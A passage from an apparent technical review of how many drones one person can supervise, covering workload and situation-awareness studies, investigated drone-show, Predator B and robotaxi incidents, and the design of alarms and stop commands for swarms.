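Predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent even with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and they could not effectively control even four.

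Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also measured lost awareness indirectly, recording it whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking it over would therefore have counted as unaware. Still, the delay from lost awareness was so much longer than the other delays that some misclassification would hardly change the conclusion.

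Designers still use the simple version, as Xu and colleagues did to choose the fleet sizes for their mixed-reality experiment. In preliminary trials, pilots needed about 5 seconds to deal with a drone taking off after charging, 38 seconds to fly one manually out of trouble and 51 seconds to replan a route. Half the interactions were take-offs, so the average interaction took between 21 and 28 seconds. Each drone needed an interaction about every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of between 9 and 12. By this estimate, pilots should have had enough time to attend to ten drones, but in the experiment they already knew much less about the drones' status with ten than with five.

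### Commands to groups

For a swarm, the formula can also greatly underestimate how many vehicles one operator can manage, because one command can direct many vehicles. If an order takes 20 seconds to give and 40 drones carry it out, the operator spends half a second per drone. An operator who can manage 12 units can manage 120 drones if each unit is a group of 10.

Taranta and colleagues describe how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, twice as many take twice the effort. If one command controls the whole group, the effort can stay almost the same however large the group is. When robots have to cooperate closely under manual control, the effort can grow faster than their number. For example, an operator using two robots to push the corners of a box has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Earlier experiments had found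 that one person could command about eight to twelve robots, so Northrop Grumman's team concluded that commanding 150 would require tactics instead of direct control.

Group commands don't remove the work caused by individual faults. If each of 174 vehicles needed 20 seconds of individual attention once an hour, the operator would spend 58 minutes of every hour on faults, not counting the time spent giving tactics. A swarm of this size therefore needs very reliable vehicles, software that deals with most faults, or another person to handle them, such as the health engineer in RISE.

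### How researchers measure awareness

Fan-out is calculated from time and doesn't measure what operators know. Researchers mostly assess that with SAGAT and SART, the two tests used in several of the experiments already described.

In SAGAT, the experimenter pauses the task, hides the screen, asks the operator questions and compares the answers with the simulation's records. The questions come from an analysis of the operator's goals and the decisions each goal requires. In the tablet experiment, Wattearachchi and colleagues paused each five-minute task twice and asked 14 questions each time. Some questions had five possible answers, and others required participants to mark squares on a blank grid, for instance to show where the hazards were. Participants could answer "I don't know", which discourages guessing.

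SAGAT measures awareness only when the experimenter pauses the task. If a drone loses its link and recovers between two pauses, the test won't show whether the operator noticed. It also relies on memory, which is a questionable standard for a large swarm. A competent operator may not know drone 83's battery level but be able to find it in two seconds, and would do badly if asked about it while the screen is blank. The method is also impractical in live flight, because no one can safely pause a hundred real drones in mid-air.

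With real vehicles, the researchers would also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. If the map is 20 seconds old, an operator who remembers it perfectly will still be wrong about where the drones are. Scoring the answers against both the map and the drones' actual positions would show whether an error came from the operator or from the outdated map.

SART needs no pause. After the task, operators rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on their attention, such as how complex and unstable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as their concentration and spare capacity. The other three concern understanding: the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is

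SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator whose ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply scores 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. Suppose the network then fails and the map freezes without warning. Nothing on the screen moves, so the task seems easy, and the operator rates demand at 6. People can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed, so the other ratings stay the same and the score rises to 29, although the operator knows less than before.

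SART is still worth using because confidence affects what operators do. Operators who are confident but wrong are more dangerous than those who know their awareness is poor, because the latter may slow down and check. Researchers can identify the overconfident operators only by giving both tests.

### What the tablet experiment found

Wattearachchi and colleagues gave their participants both tests. The correlation between SAGAT score and the final distance from the target to the centre of the active robots was −0.61, so people who answered more questions correctly tended to guide the swarm closer to the target.

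This is decent evidence that awareness and performance go together, but with 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.3 and −0.8. Everyone did the three tasks twice, and the figure comes from the second attempt, which the researchers chose partly because it had more significant correlations, so it probably overstates the relationship. When they examined the three kinds of hazard separately, overall SAGAT score correlated moderately with distance only for the hazards that spread like a fire. They also report some correlations twice with different values, such as −0.64 and −0.57 for perception.

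Practice also had mixed effects. Between the two attempts, the median distance improved from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered hazards but worsened from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones. The change with spreading hazards was not significant.

Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART, but write that participants with higher measured awareness also reported higher awareness. A higher score means better awareness on both tests, so a negative correlation means that participants who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. Either the minus sign or the description is wrong. If the sign is right, it would be a striking warning about questionnaires, but the result isn't reliable until the authors resolve the discrepancy. SART had no significant correlation with distance, which is reason enough not to use it alone.

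### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence comes from the final OFFSET exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two teams each put a large swarm under one person. One RISE user commanded 174 vehicles with the help of a support team, but could probably have described the condition of far fewer.

The rival team, CCAST, measured its commanders' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the title question of *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* with "Yes!" Their commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. Two people took turns as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger on the launch area and ran the software that dispatched the vehicles.

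On the day visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones. After the visitors left, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once. The largest swarm had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, but the two commanders shared the work on that shift.

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speaking workload every five seconds. The researchers combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload to get an overall score, nominally from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work.

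Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one overload estimate, and the longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

More vehicles did not mean more overload:

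| Shift | Vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, in a hotel because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 real, then 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17 November, high wind and network faults | varied, up to 125 simulated at one point | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two commanders, one measured | 140 real and 50 simulated | none |

The longest spell of overload came on 17 November, when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles but the network and control software kept failing. On visitors' day, the highest score came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been "neutralised" (put out of action). That day's longest spell of overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed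 new batteries. A better summary of the state of individual vehicles could have answered these questions.

The commanders' comments support this. One felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the vehicles for a task. On one shift, this commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. The commander said "we were flying blind" at another point, when the team kept giving orders even though position reports were at least half a minute behind.

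The workload scores are rough. The researchers never measured visual workload because no eye tracker fitted under the headset, although watching the swarm was most of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This constant pulls every score towards the middle and probably hides some overload and some idleness. It may be why no estimate was low enough to count as too little work. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from a typical range. The physical workload estimates were probably too high when a commander was under stress, because stress also raises the heart rate.

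Adams and colleagues conclude, with good evidence, that a trained person can deploy a swarm of this size and carry out a mission with it. But completing a mission doesn't show that the commander knew the state of each vehicle. Suppose a commander sends 100 drones to search 50 buildings, two to each, and ten drones fail at ten different buildings. The swarm still searches every building, even if the commander never learns which ten failed. CCAST's drones could swap with one another when their batteries ran low, and neutralised drones flew back by themselves, so the software also helped complete the missions. The drones in Roundtree and colleagues' simulation also usually chose well without an operator.

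The team could easily have tested what the commander knew. An experimenter already asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes, and could have added a question such as how many drones were blocked. This would have taken a few seconds, and the team could usually have checked the answer against the system's logs.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles fixed, but real swarms lose drones and receive replacements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from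 1 to 7.

The first study, with 16 people, used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between consecutive clips. These changes had little effect on accuracy, but they did affect the ratings. A swarm of a given size felt as easy or easier when the previous one had been slightly smaller, and as hard or harder when the previous one had been slightly larger. Hunt and colleagues call the second effect "workload residue", meaning that the strain of the larger swarm lingers.

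The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16. Changes of four gave roughly the same pattern as in the first study. With changes of eight, the difference in workload ratings disappeared and accuracy began to shift, falling just after the swarm grew and rising just after it shrank. Several participants described large increases as stressful or said they had panicked. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change shocks operators into a mental reset. They suggest adding drones a few at a time and removing them in larger batches.

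That advice is easy to follow when drones return to base on a schedule, but the evidence for it is weak. Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger changes would push workload ratings further from normal. The ratings moved closer to normal instead, but the researchers still count the prediction as supported because they attribute the change to the reset. The workload residue may also arise because people who rate one clip after another tend to stay near their last answer. Someone who has just given 12 drones a 5 may give 10 drones a 5 as well, without any lingering strain.

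The task was also narrow, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. Software can easily detect that a drone has vanished, and operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. The clips still show how quickly people lose track of moving dots when no alarm sounds. The effect of large changes on accuracy matters more for safety than the ratings do, because an operator is probably less likely to notice a drone going astray just after twelve replacements arrive.

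### Attention over a long watch

Too much work makes operators less aware. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in an inspection task with uncrewed vehicles. Too little work can have the same effect, because people who watch a reliable system for a long time, such as a swarm that runs smoothly for two hours, get bored and check it less. Psychologists call the gradual decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

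Cummings and Mitchell also saw operators lose awareness within half an hour. Some forgot to give a drone its next order and left it circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. The study counted awareness as lost only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the operators had time to deal with these problems.

At Fort Campbell, shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. On both 16 and 17 November, one commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 over two hours. The same commander reported feeling physically tired near the end of the longest shifts but thought sitting down would have solved the problem. *From One to Many* (2024) reports that people found the work harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Their emotional arousal also rose with the number of robots and the length of the session, so they were probably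 becoming more strained than bored.

These findings show that long sessions tire people, but neither fatigue ratings nor seven-second clips can be used to measure how many faults a swarm operator would miss in the third hour. An experimenter could test this safely in a system that mixes real and simulated vehicles, by making one simulated drone drift off course ten minutes into a shift and another three hours in, then comparing how long the operator takes to notice each. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to apply a capacity measured in a half-hour session to a whole shift.

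### Why there is no single maximum

The published numbers differ so widely because they count different things.

| Number | What it describes |
|---|---|
| fewer than 4 | drones that people absorbed in a scheduling aid could control effectively (Cummings and Mitchell) |
| about 8 | simulated search robots, each with its own goals, beyond which more robots helped little (Olsen and Wood) |
| 9 to 12 | inspection drones, calculated from Xu and colleagues' timings |
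| 103 | real and simulated vehicles that one CCAST commander deployed during a shift (Adams and colleagues) |
| 174 | vehicles under one RISE user, with a support team (Taranta and colleagues) |

Olsen and Wood expected their plateau to depend on the task, and Becker and colleagues found that some tasks have no plateau. In their game, an extra robot didn't require an extra command. Adding vehicles can also stop helping before the operator is fully occupied. If one drone can reach a casualty as fast as three, the other two add nothing, and the plateau then reflects the size of the job.

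A claim that one person can control 100 drones means little until the manufacturer explains what the person does, how often the drones need individual help, who else is on the team and how long the shift lasts. The manufacturer also has to define "control", because an operator can send 100 drones to search a town with one order but may take several minutes to notice that one of them has stopped searching.

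How quickly the operator must respond depends on the fault. If a drone with a failing battery must land within three minutes, the operator has that long to notice, choose a safe spot and send the order. A drone with a broken camera can often wait until the end of the search. With the same display, an operator might be able to supervise 100 drones if the only likely faults are broken cameras, but only ten if batteries fail without an alarm.

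## Accidents and failures when operators lacked information

Much of the public record of one person losing track of hundreds of drones comes from drone light shows. Their pilots rely on the same kind of condensed on-screen reports as swarm operators, although the drones in these shows usually do not form a true swarm.

### The Orlando light show

On the evening of 21 December 2024, the Texas company Sky Elements flew a holiday show of 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola in downtown Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off, some of the drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

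The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, first published a four-page account, the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. It gives this sequence, partly from what the pilot reported:

1. The day's preparations were standard. They included checking that the software matched on all the show computers and laying out the drones in a grid.
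2. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The team worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before the show all 500 drones were on the network.
3. The team restarted the whole fleet to bring it into "show ready" mode.
4. After the restart, every system showed green except on two drones, which the team removed.
5. The team armed the other 498 drones and started the countdown.
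6. The layers of drones rose unevenly. As they moved towards the first picture of the show, they shifted position and height, and some collided.

The file containing the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones. The show's centre was also misaligned, and its heading was off by 7 degrees. The geofence, a software boundary that drones should not cross, was too close to the audience and was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

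The preliminary report assigns no probable cause. In its final report, the NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to position the show's centre where the drones actually stood, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account from September. The centre entered in the software was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off.

A small shift can make drones cross paths. Suppose, for illustration, that the rows are a metre apart and the software gives each drone the path that starts nearest to it. After a 5-metre shift, most drones get a path meant for a drone five rows away and can still rise safely. But five rows of drones at one edge have no starting points near them, and five rows of starting points at the opposite edge have no drones. The software has to match those drones to those starting points, which sends them across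 the whole grid.

The heading error was also hard to spot on the ground. Turning the show by 7 degrees moves a point 10 metres from the pivot by only 1.2 metres, but a point 150 metres away by about 18 metres. According to WDBO, the misalignment brought the show 18 metres closer to the spectators.

The fence setting was out of date because the pilot had not updated the laptop since Sky Elements reduced the buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier. The larger buffer reduced safety, so it presumably measured how far a drone could stray beyond the line. The word "buffer" could therefore mislead a pilot into thinking that 5 was a more cautious setting than 1. The preparations were supposed to include checking that the software on every computer was up to date. Either this check didn't cover the fence, or nobody did it properly.

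WDBO's account of the final report doesn't mention the unsent file. If the file held paths recalculated for a corrected centre, then it and the misplaced centre may be parts of the same mistake, but neither account establishes this. WDBO reports that an adjustment to the show's centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. If the other two were the drones the team removed, this error did no harm.

### What "green" did not check

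Neither account lists the checks a drone had to pass to show green. Having its final flight path evidently wasn't one of them, since every drone that took off had shown green without it. The green status also didn't depend on the centre, heading or fence being correct. Most likely it covered only each drone's condition, such as its batteries, sensors and radio.

The status information did lead the team to remove two drones. That may have made the other 498 seem more trustworthy than they were, especially with only a few minutes left.

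Software could have caught the unsent file if each drone had reported a hash of its flight path. Hashes wouldn't have caught the misplaced centre, because all 498 drones can hold the same wrong number. Finding that error required comparing the plan with the actual grid. If each drone's GPS position had a random error of 2 metres, the average of 498 positions would be accurate to about 10 centimetres, apart from any error they all shared. A 5-metre gap between that average and the planned centre would have stood out.

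A second person could also have caught the error, but the NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking critical settings before launch. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reported that in January 2025 the company had called the accident an isolated incident involving actions outside its established procedures. The NTSB's later finding partly undercuts that defence, because the company lacked a procedure that might have prevented the accident.

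Sky Elements now requires two licensed pilots at each show to confirm independently that the preparations are complete. The second check can catch a wrong heading if that pilot measures it again, but not if both pilots read the same wrong number from the same screen.

### Why the pilot let the show continue

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on the ground station's telemetry. Pausing the show would have taken several steps, and the pilot would then have had to bring hundreds of drones home from the middle of their flight paths. The pilot judged it safest for the audience to let the show finish. Based on the NTSB's count of recovered and missing drones, about 48 came down, so roughly 450 completed the show and landed.

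The reasoning is plausible because paths in a light show keep drones apart only if every drone flies on schedule. A pause halfway through leaves them hovering at points that may have no planned safe route back.

But the pilot had to choose between continuing and pausing without knowing how much had gone wrong. Neither account suggests that the pilot knew during the flight that the show was 18 metres closer to the crowd than planned or that the fence was in the wrong place. Continuing was safer only if the remaining drones stayed away from the audience, and the safeguard meant to keep them away was faulty. The uneventful landing doesn't show whether the decision was right.

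The boy's family has sued the city, Sky Elements and the drones' manufacturer. According to DroneDJ (2025), the complaint alleges that Sky Elements relied on one pilot for 500 drones and lacked adequate kill-switch protocols and trained spotters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended the company's permission to fly drone shows, and the FAA (2026) later listed a pilot's licence suspension for multiple safety violations at Lake Eola. Sky Elements has a waiver again, according to the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* for 2026.

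### When the warning comes too late

The screen showed green before the drones took off in Orlando. A year and a half earlier, the pilot in Melbourne saw errors on the screen and still lost most of the fleet.

On 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones for a display over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the pilot soon realised that many drones were out of position, which was visible in the sky and from errors on the ground station. The drones nevertheless began moving automatically from the launch site towards the show area. More errors appeared on the way and became increasingly severe, and the operator lost more than 400 drones.

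The pilot had correct information, but the automatic sequence didn't wait for the pilot to act on it. Holding the drones at the launch site until the pilot confirmed would have allowed more time. It would also have used battery power on every normal evening, which is presumably why a designer might leave out such a pause.

In *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau urges operators to use effective checklists and to learn all of their system's functions and data. The emphasis on active alerting suggests that the system had useful information, but the pilot had to look for it.

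Information can also be correct at launch and wrong a few minutes later. At a July Fourth show run by Great Lakes Drone Company, 55 of 200 drones came down in a lake. In FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart*, the pilot, who is also the company's chief executive, says that every drone had locked on to at least 28 satellites before take-off. Some then lost GPS in the air. They still received commands by radio but no longer had a position fix.

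The company had programmed its drones to fly back to the launch point if a signal failed. A drone can't do that without a position fix, so the drones made an emergency landing where they were. A pilot who had seen a working radio link and a good satellite count could easily have expected them to return. This account comes only from the operator, who has an interest in showing that the emergency procedures worked.

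The evidence is thinner for a larger failure at the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026, when almost 90 of about 1,000 drones fell into Darling Harbour without injuring anyone. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) repeats the explanation that radio interference caused the failure. Interference could have blocked commands, reports or satellite signals, each of which would have left the pilot with a quite different problem. Without an investigator's findings, nobody outside the company can tell which of these was blocked.

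### One lever, two functions

The clearest investigated case of a mode error involves a single drone, a Predator B with a 20-metre wingspan. It crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in the early hours of 25 April 2006 while patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent controlled its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that one lever then changed its function:

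| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console controls the camera |
|---|---|---|
| forward | fuel valve open | iris opens wider |
| middle | fuel valve closed, so the engine stops | iris stays locked |
| back | propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | iris closes |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle, which was a safe setting when the lever controlled the camera but cut off the fuel when it controlled the aircraft.

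During the flight the first console froze, and the pilot transferred control to the second. A checklist required the pilot to move the second console's levers to match the first before the transfer. The pilot didn't consult it, one of the second console's levers stayed in the middle, and the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but couldn't tell why. Several features of the display contributed:

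- The second console's main display didn't normally show engine data, because camera operators didn't need it.
- Another screen did show engine faults, but among several other highlighted warnings and in no order of urgency.
- The same tone sounded for every fault.
- Nothing clearly indicated whether a console had frozen, so the pilot couldn't easily rule out that the second one had frozen too.

To save battery power, the aircraft switched off its satellite link and its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic control. The pilot sent it onto its lost-link route, a preset path to fly until contact returns. With its engine stopped, the aircraft sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and contact never returned. Recorded data showed that the second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a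 quick diagnosis.

Leaving the lever in the middle was a mode error, and the formal test for ambiguous modes could have revealed the hazard from the design alone. The problem had also occurred in flight in July 2004, when a Coast Guard crew accidentally cut the fuel to a very similar aircraft while switching positions but managed to restart the engine.

A logbook recorded nine console freezes in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff treated the freezes as routine and turned the power off and on again. Before the last flight, they swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this may have moved the fault to the backup console.

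The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor the border agency had required. Contributing factors included the repeated freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B.

After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer between the two consoles while their levers were in different positions. This would help more than a better checklist because it protects a pilot who is rushing, as pilots do when a console has frozen. The NTSB couldn't judge whether the change worked because the border agency and the manufacturer had not released the details it had asked for.

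The investigation also found that the lost-link route was so complicated that pilots didn't know which way the aircraft would first fly. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at take-off and didn't raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. The agency had also revised its routes without telling air traffic control, so after a lost link the controllers could have been looking for the aircraft along an old route. An operator with twenty drones could have twenty lost-link settings to keep current, and an outdated one would go unnoticed until that drone's link failed.

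### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, and some blocked traffic. The taxis operate independently rather than coordinating as a swarm, but they depended on a small group of people much as a swarm depends on its operator.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that this is the safest choice. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

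A backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute they keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait about 20 minutes. A system that had coped with smaller power cuts could therefore fail in a big one. These numbers are invented, because Waymo published neither its staffing nor the length of the delays.

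A single event made many vehicles need help at once, as happens when a relay fails in a swarm. The simple fan-out formula doesn't allow for this. The cars' requests were also nearly identical, but remote workers had to answer each one separately. Waymo's remedy is to send the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, which in effect replaces hundreds of separate answers with one message and lets the cars cross dark junctions more decisively.

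That remedy works only if the message arrives. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and raises the possibility of hundreds of taxis being stuck after an earthquake. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention phone networks, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting in a queue and how many had lost contact. Extra staff would help only the cars in the queue.

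Some of the taxis were blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars in the right order, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. A true swarm would have an advantage here, as long as its vehicles could still communicate.

### Sorting the failures

The accidents below differ in where the information went wrong. Some entries are findings, and others are inferences from what investigators or companies reported.

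| What was wrong with the information | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| missing | Nogales: no engine data on the second console's main display | pilot's statement and NTSB finding |
| missing | San Francisco: cars lacked information about the wider power cut | inferred from Waymo's remedy |
| out of date | Orlando: old fence setting on the laptop | NTSB finding, reported by WDBO |
| out of date | July Fourth show: satellite count from before take-off | inferred from the pilot's account in FLYING |
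| wrong | Orlando: centre and heading of the show | NTSB finding, reported by WDBO |
| hidden by a summary | Orlando: "green" with no final flight paths on board | inferred from the NTSB preliminary report |
| misread because of mode | Nogales: lever left in the camera position | NTSB finding; "mode error" is a classification added here |
| correct but too late | Docklands: errors appeared, but the drones moved on | ATSB finding |
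| correct but too late | San Francisco: answers delayed by the backlog | Waymo's account |

The Sydney case can't be placed in the table until someone establishes what the interference blocked. The Orlando accident appears three times, as closely investigated accidents typically do. The wrong heading, the old fence setting and the uninformative green status were separate faults, and each removed a chance to notice or contain the others.

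The type of failure determines which remedy would have worked. In Orlando, a faster radio network would only have sent the wrong heading to every drone sooner. A clearer engine warning could have saved the Predator after the mistake, but a lock that required the levers to match would have prevented the mistake. In San Francisco, the cars' requests to remote staff were reasonable and the answers probably were too, so better displays for the staff would have helped only by speeding up each answer.

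Official causes are a poor guide to how missing information contributes to accidents. In both of its investigations, the NTSB named a pilot's failure to do something as the probable cause, or part of it. Those findings are accurate but incomplete, because the same reports also describe a lever with two functions and a company with no second check. A designer who reads only the probable cause might miss these problems and conclude that pilots need to be more careful.

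### What the public record leaves out

Comparable public accounts of accidents with military swarms or groups of delivery drones are hard to find. This says little about how often they happen. The Nogales investigation shows how such information goes missing even when a civilian agency operates the aircraft and an independent board investigates:

- The border agency classified its entire flight authorisation as security sensitive, so the NTSB could discuss some of the safety problems only in general terms.
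- The FAA had limited authority over government aircraft, which left the agency largely to regulate itself.
- After the aircraft disappeared from radar, the pilot made calls by telephone that nobody recorded.
- In November 2006 another of the agency's Predators ran off a runway after a console froze and a camera fault changed the pilot's view. The NTSB's letter of October 2007 describes this as something it had only recently learned.

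The nine console freezes before the crash had been recorded in a local logbook. The NTSB asked the FAA to require all operators of uncrewed aircraft to report safety incidents and malfunctions within 30 days.

Military records are probably even less complete, although this is an inference. Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy and usually investigate their own accidents. A unit that loses a cheap drone at the front may not report it, and if the drone vanished under jamming or fire, nobody can say whether its operator had misread the screen. A unit in combat will rarely recover even one memory card, whereas investigators in Orlando had the cards from more than forty drones.

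Near misses leave even less evidence. If an operator sends a command in the wrong mode and the drone misses everything, there is no wreck, and the operator may never notice the error. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate an accident rate or to determine whether light shows are more dangerous than other uses. Accidents at light shows are also much harder to hide, because they happen in front of crowds with cameras.

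## Alarms, stop commands and rules

An operator with a hundred vehicles will always lack information about some of them and must still be able to act safely. Alarms can show which vehicles are in trouble, and a stop command can limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. When the operator can't communicate with a vehicle, its safety depends on the fallback behavior somebody chose before take-off.

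### Alarms for exceptions

A display that draws attention only to exceptions lets the operator ignore whatever is going well. Taranta and colleagues report that in RISE, a building known to contain a threat pulsed red on the map, so the operator could find it at a glance. The method works only if exceptions are rare, which is hard to achieve with many vehicles.

If each of 100 vehicles gives one false alarm every ten flight hours, the operator gets ten an hour. Someone flying only one of these vehicles, in half-hour flights, would get a false alarm on about one flight in twenty and would probably think the system was excellent. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for chemical plants and refineries, about six alarms an hour is acceptable and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. The false alarms alone would exceed the acceptable rate and come close to the maximum.

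If each vehicle in a swarm of 100 develops a real fault every 100 flight hours and raises a false alarm every 10, the swarm will produce one real alarm and ten false ones an hour. An operator who investigates them all will find a fault one time in eleven, even if the software detects every fault. For half the alarms to be real, each vehicle would have to fly 100 hours between false alarms.

In experiments with a simulated drone, published in 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that false alarms made participants less ready to respond when the alarm sounded. When the alarm missed faults, participants were less willing to trust its silence and spent more attention checking the gauges themselves. A swarm operator can't check a hundred sets of gauges, so missed faults may do more harm in a swarm than with one drone.

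Designers can remove many false alarms by having the software wait until a fault has lasted a few seconds before it raises an alarm. The length of the wait should depend on the fault. Five seconds hardly matters for a broken camera, but a drone heading for a no-fly zone at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. Operators can be reassured by a lack of alarms only if the vehicle can still send one, so the software also has to treat a missing heartbeat as an exception.

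### Grouping and ranking alarms

When a relay fails and forty drones lose contact, a simple system sounds forty alarms. The operator then has to read through a list of mostly redundant entries, which may include a battery warning from another drone. If the software has a record of which drones were using the relay, it can replace the forty entries with one, such as "Relay 7 down: 40 drones out of contact". Otherwise it can group alarms of the same kind that come from the same area within a few seconds.

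The timing of alarms is quite a good clue to whether they share a cause. With ten independent false alarms an hour, the chance of three or more in any given minute is only about 1 in 1,500, so three within a minute probably have a shared cause.

But grouping can hide faults. A filter that discards a second "battery fault" alarm within a minute is useful for one drone with a flickering sensor. If the filter ignores which drone sent the alarm, however, and several drones carry batteries from the same bad batch, it will report the first failure and discard others that follow within the minute as duplicates. The filter has to match the vehicle as well as the fault. A group alarm that the operator has already acknowledged should sound again if the group grows.

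If one of the forty silent drones crashed during the relay failure, the other 39 will report again once the relay is working. Closing the group alarm at that point would hide the crash. The alarm should instead change to "Relay 7 restored: 39 of 40 back, drone 12 silent".

The order of the list matters as well. The newest alarm is often not the most urgent, so a better ranking uses the time left to act and the harm that a delay would cause:

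| Alarm | Raised | Time left to act | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 31 approaching a no-fly zone | 5 s ago | 20 s | 1 |
| Drone 8 must land soon, crowd below | 40 s ago | 90 s | 2 |
| Drone 12 has no camera picture | just now | until the search ends | 3 |

The alarm ranking has to change as time runs out, but if rows move while the operator is reaching for one, the operator may click the wrong one. The software can freeze the order while the pointer is over the list and show new urgent alarms separately.

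### Stopping a dense group

A driver who is unsure what is wrong can usually brake, but a swarm has several kinds of stop, and each creates a different danger when vehicles are close together.

| Command | What the vehicles do | Danger in a dense group |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | stop but keep their tasks | vehicles that receive the order late run into those that have stopped |
| Hold | stay in place until ordered to move | all the batteries run down together, and fixed-wing aircraft need room to circle |
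| Return | fly back to a landing site | routes converge and a queue forms |
| Land | descend where they are | upper drones come down on lower ones, or on people, roads or water |
| Cut power | stop their motors | aircraft fall on whatever is below |

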